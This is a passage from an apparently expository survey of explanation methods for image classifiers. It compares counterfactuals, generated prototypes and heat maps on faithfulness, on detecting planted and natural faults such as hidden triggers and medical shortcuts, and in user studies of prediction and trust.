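$S_{y^+}(x)$ is the classifier's score for the target class. Inputs with higher scores are more probable under the formula, whether or not they look natural. The formula resembles the one Zhou and colleagues use for sampling, but omits the distribution of natural images. Altmeyer and colleagues measure a counterfactual's faithfulness by its average distance from samples drawn from the distribution the formula defines, and its plausibility by its average distance from real examples.

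Their own method, ECCCo, adds two terms to Wachter and colleagues' formula. One favours a high score for the wanted class, and the other penalises uncertainty about the label. The table shows results on Californian house-price data for two groups of neural networks, the second trained both to classify the data and to model them. Lower numbers are better.

| Networks | Method | Distance from the model's samples | Distance from real examples |
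|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also trained to model the data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also trained to model the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE produced the most plausible counterfactuals. ECCCo produced the most faithful ones, but they were also the least plausible. This conflict between plausibility and faithfulness almost disappeared for the second group, because a network that has learned what the data look like can yield plausible counterfactuals without much help from a generator.

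ECCCo has an advantage in this comparison because it optimises nearly the same quantity that is used to measure faithfulness. The differences between methods were also tiny on handwritten digits, with distances between 0.243 and 0.248 for an ordinary network. The results are stronger evidence for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility than for any ranking of methods on images.

Choosing a prior therefore involves the same trade-off as it does for prototypes. A weak prior lets the search show whatever the model responds to, but people may be unable to read the result. A strong prior gives readable pictures that partly describe the generator. When Altmeyer and colleagues applied a mild restriction, limiting ECCCo to the main directions of variation in the digits, its counterfactuals became more plausible but slightly less faithful to a simple network. They suspect that vulnerable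 networks are sensitive to the small variations this step removes.

A weak prior also makes counterfactuals less likely to work on a retrained copy of the classifier. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this by removing the generator from its method, SCE. On simple images of a square, the flip rate fell from 100 to 48.5 per cent, and only 41.4 per cent of the remaining flips also worked on a retrained copy, compared with 96.1 per cent with the generator. The other flips did reveal something true about the classifier, but it was mostly specific to one set of weights.

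### Testing whether a counterfactual is faithful

The simplest test is to undo the edits one at a time. If the horse picture has a new coat and greener grass, and restoring the old grass leaves the label at "horse", the change to the grass didn't matter. QuAC, the method behind the study of fruit fly synapses, automates a version of this. Undoing edits reveals changes that the classifier ignores, but it can't reveal a cue that the generator left out of the picture.

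Other tests change the classifier. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) randomised a classifier's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done to test heat maps. They generated counterfactuals, for instance from "cheetah" to "leopard", for six trained ImageNet networks and one with random weights. With their standard settings, the random network never assigned the target class. This is reassuring, because that network has learned nothing about leopards for a counterfactual to show.

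Väth and colleagues also used a committee of other classifiers to check whether each result belonged to the wanted class, and counted the result as adversarial if the committee disagreed with the explained classifier. This test can penalize a faithful explanation. If a classifier relies on a copyright tag to recognize horses, a zebra with a tag is the right counterfactual for "horse", but a committee of better classifiers will still classify the image as a zebra.

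The imitation classifier that Bender and Morik use to confirm flips avoids this problem, because it is likely to rely on the tag too. As another check, *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021) trains a second classifier on real images of one class and counterfactuals for the other, and uses it to compute a score called classifier discrepancy.

We know what the picture should show only when the fault has been planted. In their 2025 tests, Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to photographs of faces, so that the mark correlated with smiling, and trained a classifier on them. They then used the counterfactuals to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the right answer corrected the training data, and the researchers retrained the classifier. They measured the gain, which is the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared. If errors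 fall from 40 to 20 per cent, the gain is 50 per cent.

| Method | Flip rate | Flips that also work on the copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped most of the labels, but its flips rarely carried over to the copy and were nearly useless for the repair. SCE did much better, although its gain fell to 30.9 per cent with a vision transformer.

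The images of squares allowed an even more direct test for missing cues. The classifier was supposed to judge the brightness of the square but had learned to rely mainly on the background. Bender and colleagues divided the rate at which the counterfactuals changed the background by the rate at which the classifier followed it. The result was 104 per cent for SCE, 37 per cent for ACE and 7 per cent for FastDiME. It was zero for DiME, so someone who relied on its pictures would have missed the classifier's main cue.

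### What the transfer test misses

A newer benchmark shows that a flip can carry over to a copy and still be a poor explanation. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier for blond hair. In 98 per cent of its training images, the person's sex predicted the hair colour. Their method, DiDAE, extends Bender and Morik's. An older method, DAE, moves every image in the same direction.

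| Method | Flips that also work on the copy | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 95.4% | 5.0% | 15.6 |
| DiME | 19.9% | 16.0% | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 28.5% | 13.1% | 1.5 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 35.5% | 14.3 |

DAE had almost the highest transfer rate and the lowest gain. One of its edits changes hair colour, make-up and apparent sex together, so the picture doesn't show which change mattered. SCE had the highest transfer rate, but it often painted masks and textures onto the faces. Some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer test can't detect them.

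They give the gain more weight for this reason, because the repaired classifier learns nothing from a meaningless pattern. But the gain is a coarse measure, it depends on who labels the counterfactuals, and a classifier without a fault has nothing to repair. The ranking also varies. SCE had a higher gain than DiDAE on the squares (90.6 against 77.0 per cent). SCE's result for blond hair comes from a single run.

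DiDAE also makes it possible to count how many edits lose their effect when they are turned into images. It edits an image's embedding along directions from a dictionary, each of which ideally represents one visual concept. The researchers planted a false association with jets of water in a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped a simplified copy of the classifier 444 times. After the generator had turned these edits into images, 109 flipped the real classifier, and in 92 of those the intended feature had also changed in the right direction. For another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", only 4 of 309 flips survived. The losses could come from the simplified copy or from the generator. Either way, counting only flips of the simplified copy would have ranked the "hertfordshire" direction second, although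 it is nearly irrelevant.

### Several counterfactuals for one decision

Even a perfectly faithful counterfactual shows only one way to change the decision. Model A, which multiplies its two features, has two equally near counterfactuals at (1, 1), one that lowers $x_1$ and one that lowers $x_2$. A user who sees only one of them will think that the decision depended on that feature alone. The same problem occurs with real classifiers. In the 2025 study by Bender and colleagues, one classifier changed its decision from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair became darker, and also when the person grew a beard. The picture with darker hair makes the classifier look sound, but the one with the beard shows that it confuses hair colour with sex.

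Running a randomised search several times may produce both pictures, but nothing forces it to. SCE therefore blocks the changes that it has already used, so that the next counterfactual has to find another route. Bender and colleagues measure the variety of two counterfactuals by the angle between their changes:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$$

$\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ list how much each visual attribute changed. The score is 0 if both counterfactuals change the same attributes in the same proportions, and 1 if the changes are at right angles. For blond hair, SCE scored 0.76 and the other methods between 0.39 and 0.52.

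The score depends heavily on which attributes the researchers count. The 2025 study used 40 facial attributes. The 2026 benchmark used only blondness and maleness, with a different classifier, and SCE scored just 0.23, compared with DiDAE's 0.72. Bender and colleagues concede that this comparison favours DiDAE, because the same labels defined both DiDAE's directions and the measure.

Generating a wider variety of counterfactuals takes more computing time. SCE repeats the whole search for each one, at roughly 50 seconds apiece on faces, so ten alternatives for one photograph would take more than eight minutes. The 2025 study generated only one or two per image. DiDAE analyses the photograph once and then needs one more pass through the generator for each alternative. But it can only vary what its dictionary contains, so a cue with no corresponding direction won't appear in any of the pictures.

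It is also unclear how much variety users need. When Bender and colleagues removed SCE's blocking step in the test with squares, diversity fell from 0.96 to 0.07, but the gain fell only from 93.4 to 89.9 per cent. One kind of counterfactual was nearly enough to repair a classifier with one main fault. A person who wants to contest a decision may need more alternatives, since they might be unable to make the change the first one suggests.

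A varied set of generated inputs can still miss causes when either one alone is enough to sustain the model's decision. In model B, lowering either feature changes nothing while the other stays at 1. The blond-hair classifier behaved similarly because it relied on both hair colour and sex. When DiDAE changed only one of them, the other still supported the original label, and the decision flipped only about half the time. Changing both at once flips the decision more reliably, but the resulting image doesn't show the effect of each feature separately.

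## Which kind helps to find faults nobody has looked for?

Suppose a classifier labels any picture that has a copyright tag as a horse, and nobody suspects it. Relevance scores can reveal this fault only if someone computes them for a photograph with a tag. If one photograph in 3,000 has a tag, a person who inspects heat maps of the scores for 100 random photographs has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need about 2,100 maps for an even chance. Synthesis could avoid this problem, because an image generated to get a high horse score might include a tag.

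Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2023, when there were few known cases of explanation tools finding previously unknown faults. They added that someone who already has the revealing photographs may learn just as much from how the model labels them. But the argument only shows that synthesis *could* find the fault. The search may not produce the tag, and people may not recognise it if it does, so Casper and colleagues tested a range of methods on faults they had planted.

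### Twelve planted faults

They gave a small share of ImageNet's training photographs a trigger and a false label, and trained ResNet50 on the result. The network learned 12 faults, four of each type:

- Patches are small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- Styles are textures applied to the whole photograph. The look of a jaguar's coat makes it answer "vizsla", a breed of dog.
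- Natural features are objects that happen to be in the photograph. A fork makes it answer "cicada".

Patches and styles changed the label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, while natural features changed it in 31 to 43 per cent. Half of the patches and styles worked on only one class. A strawberry, for example, changed the label of a red wolf to "goose".

Attribution had an advantage in this test because all the images already contained a trigger. Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution tools on 100 images with patches and measured how closely each heat map correlated with the patch's position. For comparison, they scored an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten didn't.

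The measure is rather harsh, since a map that marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.69, although a person would spot the patch immediately. The test may also have suited occlusion, which covers one compact region at a time. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

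For synthesis, they tested nine methods, none of which had access to the triggers. Some generated class prototypes, while others generated a patch that gives many photographs the target label when pasted into them, a bit like a counterfactual that has to work for every photograph. They then surveyed 1,000 people to measure how useful the images were. Each participant saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger for each fault from eight options.

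Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and the best method reached 49 per cent. The most successful methods were the ones that made patches with an image generator, a variant that replaced the generated patches with similar real pictures, and one kind of class prototype. Prototypes built from waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, showed no convincing success, and no method did on the style faults. Images for neurons inside the network helped less than images for the class, probably because no single neuron represents the trigger.

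Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis gets better results with less to work from, but they didn't test the two kinds of tool on the same task. The attribution tools had to outline a patch pixel by pixel, while people shown the synthesised images had to pick the right answer from eight options. Nobody gave people the heat maps and the same eight options. They would probably have done very well, since a smiley pasted onto a photograph is hard to miss even without a heat map. Someone who audits a real model has no list of options, and planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so the 49 per cent is probably too high for real faults.

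### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up with the same network. Entrants could try to beat the 49 per cent and to identify four secret triggers by any means. The triggers were a spoon ("lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag").

| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
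|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Real pictures similar to generated patches | 1 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Class prototypes | 3 |
| Moore and colleagues | Generated triggers, refined with a text description | 3 |
| Nicolson | A list of words | 4 |
| Yun and colleagues | Patches from a retrained image generator | 4 |

Yun and colleagues also set a record in the survey. Tagade and Rumbelow's only miss was close: their prototypes suggested a Christmas tree instead of a potted plant.

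Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, generates no images at all. A language model first suggests words related to the ImageNet classes. For each word, the method computes a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations $a$ and measures how fast the class score rises in that direction:

$$\text{sensitivity} = v \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}$$

It then compares the result with that of an ordinary ImageNet network. If the drum score responds to "carrot" only in the faulty network, the carrot is probably the trigger.

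TextCAVs relies on a gradient, as many attribution methods do, but it needs the right word on its list rather than a photograph of a drum with a carrot. The argument against attribution therefore applies to scores for the pixels of a given image, not to every use of gradients.

Both entries with a perfect score compared the faulty network with a clean one. Auditors rarely have a clean copy of the model, so the same methods may do worse in practice. Style triggers also remained hard to find in the competition, whereas people have now found every patch and natural feature trigger with the help of at least one method.

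### Both kinds on the same task

Denain and Steinhardt (2022) come closer to a fair comparison in *Auditing Visualizations*. They collected 24 ResNet-50 networks trained in unusual ways and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random seed. For each network, they generated explanations of 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs. A method counted as detecting a fault if its pictures for the unusual network differed from the normal networks' pictures more than any normal network's pictures did.

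They tested four attribution methods and one synthesis method, called caricatures. A caricature is an image generated to exaggerate one layer's response to a given photograph. All five methods detected most of the networks whose accuracy had clearly dropped. The table shows how many of the subtler faults each detected. The fourth attribution method, a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, had the same results as Grad-CAM.

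| Fault | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither kind is better overall. The caricatures' success with hidden triggers and Integrated Gradients' perfect result for printed class numbers both look fairly solid. When Denain and Steinhardt measured the difference between pictures in two other ways, the caricatures still detected five or six of the six networks with hidden triggers, and Integrated Gradients still detected all four networks for printed class numbers.

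The second task was to pick out the images on which a network behaves abnormally. Attribution was clearly better at detecting hidden triggers. Given one image with the trigger and one without, all four attribution methods ranked them correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, while most caricatures were close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. This fits quite well with the original argument that attribution is good at recognising a revealing image once somebody has found one.

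Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, so the failures are more informative than the successes. A program also made all the comparisons, using 12 normal networks as a reference, and nobody checked whether a person could have named the fault from the pictures.

### Heat maps and unsuspected cues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a person can use heat maps to find a fault without being told what to look for. They trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of hands, detect arthritis in knees and name dog breeds while relying on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

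When the hand X-ray contained the tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. When the tag was absent, the maps could not mark it. The faulty and normal networks' maps still differed on such pictures (the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation), but that difference doesn't show that a tag is the cause. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the cue was present and known.

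False alarms were also common. On tagged dog photographs, the maps of a normal network, which ignores the tag, still scored 0.73–0.81 for similarity to the ideal map for a faulty one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. An obvious way to check is to remove the tag and see whether the network's prediction changes.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that there might be a false cue. In both groups, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps from SmoothGrad, so the maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The only people who clearly rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cue and saw scores for named concepts,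 which came from an older method related to TextCAVs.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection. A program that has both a faulty and a normal network can detect a difference between their explanations, but a person with only one network has to notice something odd in the explanation itself. Adebayo and colleagues included no generated images in their measurements or their survey, so their results show a weakness of attribution but not that synthesis would do better.

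### Faults that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues also used synthesis to look for faults that arose in ordinary training. Their program, SNAFUE, generates patches that change the label a network gives a photograph. It then searches about 265,000 real pictures for those that the network represents most similarly to the patches, and keeps the ten that work best.

The program found that adding a picture of a cat to an image of an envelope can make the classifier label it a "carton", and that adding a picture of a young child to an image of a tandem bicycle can make it label the bicycle a "tricycle". These faults probably come from the training data, in which children often appear with tricycles. Without human help, the program also found working patches for all nine attacks of this kind that earlier researchers had published.

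Casper and colleagues then tried 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. For about one pair in five, the best picture changed the label on at least half of the photographs tested. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one picture in 1,000 did so. The method therefore seems most useful for classes that the network already tends to confuse.

### Audits of skin-cancer classifiers

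The most thorough audits with generated counterfactuals are in medicine. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

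Generators trained for each classifier turned a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier rated more benign and one that it rated more malignant. Comparing two generated images guards against mistaking artifacts of the generator for features the classifier uses, since the artifacts appear in both images. Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these pairs, without knowing which version was which, and described every difference in their own words.

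Much of what DeGrave and colleagues found was reassuring. All five classifiers relied on darker pigmentation of the lesion, and all but one consistently treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. But the classifiers also responded to the hair and texture of the surrounding skin, and to a pink tint over the whole image. In clinical photographs, darker background skin shifted their predictions towards malignancy. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from skin tone or lighting, because the generators may change both together, but they consider either explanation worrying.

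The pink tint was the only cue the researchers could confirm with a separate experiment, because they had no reliable way to edit most of the others in isolation. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images by a fixed amount and recorded the new predictions. Making the images pinker moved one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. This is strong evidence that the tint affected the predictions, since the colour shift didn't involve a generator.

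The evidence for the remaining cues is the dermatologists' descriptions and the generators' training, which penalised changes that didn't affect the prediction. Possible causes are even more speculative. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit some of the clinical photographs, but in the images taken through a magnifying dermatoscope, hair usually went with the benign version.

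### Eyeliner and collarbones

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx, which changes one visual attribute at a time, to eight tasks with eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute might mean.

Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart, which suggests that the method works. Others were probably shortcuts. For example, thicker eyeliner made a classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also went with a higher predicted probability of being female, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to sex.

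A classifier that predicted patients' race from chest X-rays responded to the position of the collarbones, which depends partly on whether the patient is standing or lying in a hospital bed. Lang and colleagues checked the data and found that the racial mix did differ between the two kinds of X-ray, in the direction that the collarbone position implied (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*). The classifier could have learned the cue from this difference, but the check doesn't prove that it did. Lang and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, and the experts could see some attributes that they couldn't explain.

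These audits support synthesis for a different reason than Casper and colleagues give. The eyeliner was already in the photographs, so a heat map could have marked the eyelids, but the counterfactual showed what about the eyelids mattered. StylEx learns to generate images from the classifier's own training images, so it cannot reveal a cue that is absent from them either. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for features that rarely appear in the images they examined, such as patches.

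DeGrave and colleagues suspect that heat maps would have missed most of the attributes they found. This is plausible for a tint that covers the whole image, but they didn't give the dermatologists heat maps for comparison. Nobody has a complete list of what these classifiers rely on, so we also can't tell how many faults either audit missed.

### Newer methods that write and test hypotheses

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts counterfactual audits to models that predict a number instead of a class, and reports that they can reveal false cues in these models too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats these audits as an alternative to LRP for finding shortcuts.

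A bigger change is to let a language model run the investigation. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a program called SAIA, which works as follows:

1. Look at the images with the highest scores for a class and suggest what the classifier might rely on.
2. Generate new images or edit existing ones to test the idea, and revise it.
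3. Write down a conclusion, such as "the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings".
4. Generate fresh images with and without the supposed cue. If the scores don't differ as predicted, start again.

The last step is useful because it tests the explanation on images that weren't used to produce it. In one run, the scores turned out to depend on a child interacting with the teddy bear, not on the classroom.

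Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted faults of 18 types. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier programs that skip the final check. When the fault was strong, a separate language model that had been given the right answer chose SAIA's descriptions over the alternatives in about 60 per cent of comparisons. This is a fairly modest lead, as 50 per cent would mean no difference. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so a current model might do better.

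SAIA also found faults that nobody had reported in widely used models. CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them and scientists partly by a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8, which Li and colleagues tested as an object detector for autonomous driving, relies partly on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It may therefore give a lower score to a pedestrian who steps into the road elsewhere, which could matter a great deal. But the supporting tests used generated images, and real street scenes would be a better check.

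SAIA can only test what the language model proposes and the image generator can draw. It did worse when Li and colleagues planted unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responds only to men, probably because the language model favoured the usual ones. SAIA identified both of a model's cues in four out of five cases when the model required both at once, but in only one out of five when either was enough, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first.

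## Which kind helps people predict, judge or contest a decision?

Most people who see an explanation want to predict what a model will do, judge whether to follow its advice, or contest a decision it made about them, rather than find hidden faults. Experiments on these tasks have produced conflicting results and are rare compared with the number of new methods. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had tested only about 7 per cent of more than 100 counterfactual methods on users.

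### Generated images and ordinary photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether generated images help people predict what a feature map in the classifier Inception V1 responds to. Participants saw images that activate the feature map strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The example images were either generated with the method in *Feature Visualization* or photographs taken from ImageNet.

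The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with generated images and 92 per cent with photographs. Guessing would be right half the time, and people who saw no examples did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs, and people who knew such networks well did no better than laypeople. With one example image instead of nine, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for generated images and 73 per cent for photographs.

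This task probably favours photographs, because the new images were photographs too. If a unit responds to fur, a participant can match one picture of a dog with another without noticing the fur. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that generated images are useful because they separate a feature such as fur from whatever usually appears with it.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore designed a harder test. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which should be easy for someone who knows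 what the unit responds to.

Each of five groups had 50 crowd workers:

| Example images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the key region | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the group without examples differed from the others by more than chance would usually produce. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, without any example images.

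Generated images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The test could have missed some of their benefit, because the square had a fixed size and covered about a sixth of the picture. Both experiments also used units inside the network, and people may find a class prototype easier to interpret because the class has a name.

In the user studies of *VITAL*, people judged how well an image matched a given word or a set of real pictures, and its images did better than those of earlier methods. This measures how recognisable the images are, but not whether people who saw them could predict what the network would do.

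### Counterfactuals and heat maps of chest X-rays

The best result for counterfactuals comes from a study of a pneumonia classifier. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN to alter X-rays so that the classifier's label changed from healthy to diseased, or the reverse. They divided 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care, into three groups, which saw counterfactuals, LRP heat maps or LIME heat maps. Each person looked at 12 X-rays, half of them misclassified, and predicted the classifier's label for each.

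People who saw counterfactuals made much better predictions than people who saw heat maps, by 1.47 standard deviations for LRP and 1.55 for LIME. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group did better than about 93 per cent of the people who saw heat maps. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations.

Mertes and colleagues attribute the advantage to the task. Pneumonia shows up as cloudy areas in the lungs, and healthy lungs are clear in the same places, so a heat map may mark the same region for either diagnosis. A counterfactual shows the cloudiness appearing or disappearing. Some people who were shown heat maps concluded that the classifier was looking at the spine, the heart or the abdomen.

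However, the counterfactuals may also have revealed the classifier's answer. Each one was generated to show the opposite diagnosis, so a participant who saw the lungs become clearer could infer that the classifier had predicted "pneumonia". That is a legitimate use of an explanation, but it doesn't require much understanding of the classifier, and it doesn't help with an X-ray that has no counterfactual.

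A second measure is less open to this objection. After making their predictions, participants described in their own words what the classifier bases its decisions on. The counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness or clarity more often than the LRP group (by 0.85 standard deviations) and the LIME group (by 0.66). This is good evidence that the counterfactual group had learned something about the classifier, but the experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the heat maps helped or did harm.

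People trusted the classifier more with counterfactuals than with LRP, but not significantly more than with LIME, even though the LIME group was much worse at predicting the classifier's answers. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most of the 26 medical experts preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, but they were neutral on whether either method increased their trust.

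### Peeky and Stretchy

Counterfactuals can help people more than heat maps do, yet no more than a much simpler aid. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared explanations with a grid of 50 ordinary input images, sorted by the classifier's score. They invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ mainly in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape also correlated with the type of animal, but background and posture did not.

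The study kept 192 of its 240 participants, excluding those whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. One group saw counterfactuals that gradually turned one animal into the other. Another saw the sorted images, and a third saw "concepts", sets of images with a relevant region highlighted, a bit like heat maps. Participants then said whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

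| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from sorted images overall, but they helped people notice the colour, the subtler cue. In all three groups, some participants reasoned that if colour mattered, all Peekies would have to be the same colour. Most of them missed that colour mattered, because it only shifts the odds. Participants shown concepts did worse than guessing. They couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal indicated colour, shape or posture.

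The counterfactual group did worse on the background because the pictures changed the background slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background changed by 0.045 and the animal's colour by 0.440. Of the 21 people who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

Participants who called the background relevant weren't entirely wrong if they took "relevant" to mean "able to change the decision". When Sixt and colleagues changed only the background, the classifier's decision flipped in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.9 per cent for block shape. They counted the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, whereas rounder blocks tended to push the score one way.

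Sixt and colleagues deliberately didn't ask whether the classifier was fit for use, because people in their pilot studies had approved a classifier even when they knew it was biased.

### Loans and house prices

Counterfactuals do less well in the newer studies, which use tables of data. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people in six groups each decided on eight loan applications. Some groups had no AI or saw only its prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Others also saw an explanation, such as a bar chart of SHAP scores or three counterfactual applications. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

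Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP scores, but their decisions weren't worse. Accuracy tended to be higher with both kinds of explanation, though neither effect met the study's strict threshold for significance.

In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals seem to have multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong, and to have made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano interpret these results as a trade-off, in which counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the AI is right. A simpler interpretation seems to be that counterfactuals helped people overrule bad advice. That would be valuable, but a new experiment needs to test it.

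In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with either no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a range of counterfactuals. A single counterfactual might be that the AI would predict a higher price if the house were 120 square metres, while a range might be "between 115 and 130 square metres".

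In the first of the experiment's three stages, participants saw the AI's price and estimated the true one. Only those shown ranges did significantly better than those without an explanation. In the second, they estimated the AI's price without seeing it, and no group did significantly better than another. In the third, they chose whether they or the AI should estimate the price. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those without explanations, but this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

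On the scale used by Röber and colleagues, ranges reduced the error by 0.164, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. The differences between the three weren't significant, so the researchers' description of ranges as clearly superior is too strong. The first stage is also an imperfect test of understanding, because people could do well just by staying close to the AI's price. The second stage tests understanding more directly, and no explanation helped there.

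### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from what the studies measure. In the loan study, counterfactuals were rated least clear but showed signs of improving decisions. In the X-ray study, people trusted LIME nearly as much as counterfactuals, but it was much less helpful for predicting the classifier. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation must first reflect the model's reasoning accurately, and people must then be able to understand it. Ratings of satisfaction or trust don't directly test either condition.

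The type of data also matters. A heat map of an image can't show which property of a region mattered, but in a table the feature's name, such as "income", identifies the property. Counterfactuals are less appealing for tables than for images. People can see at a glance that a lung has become clearer, but to understand a changed loan application they have to compare several rows of figures, which is harder than reading a bar chart of relevance scores.

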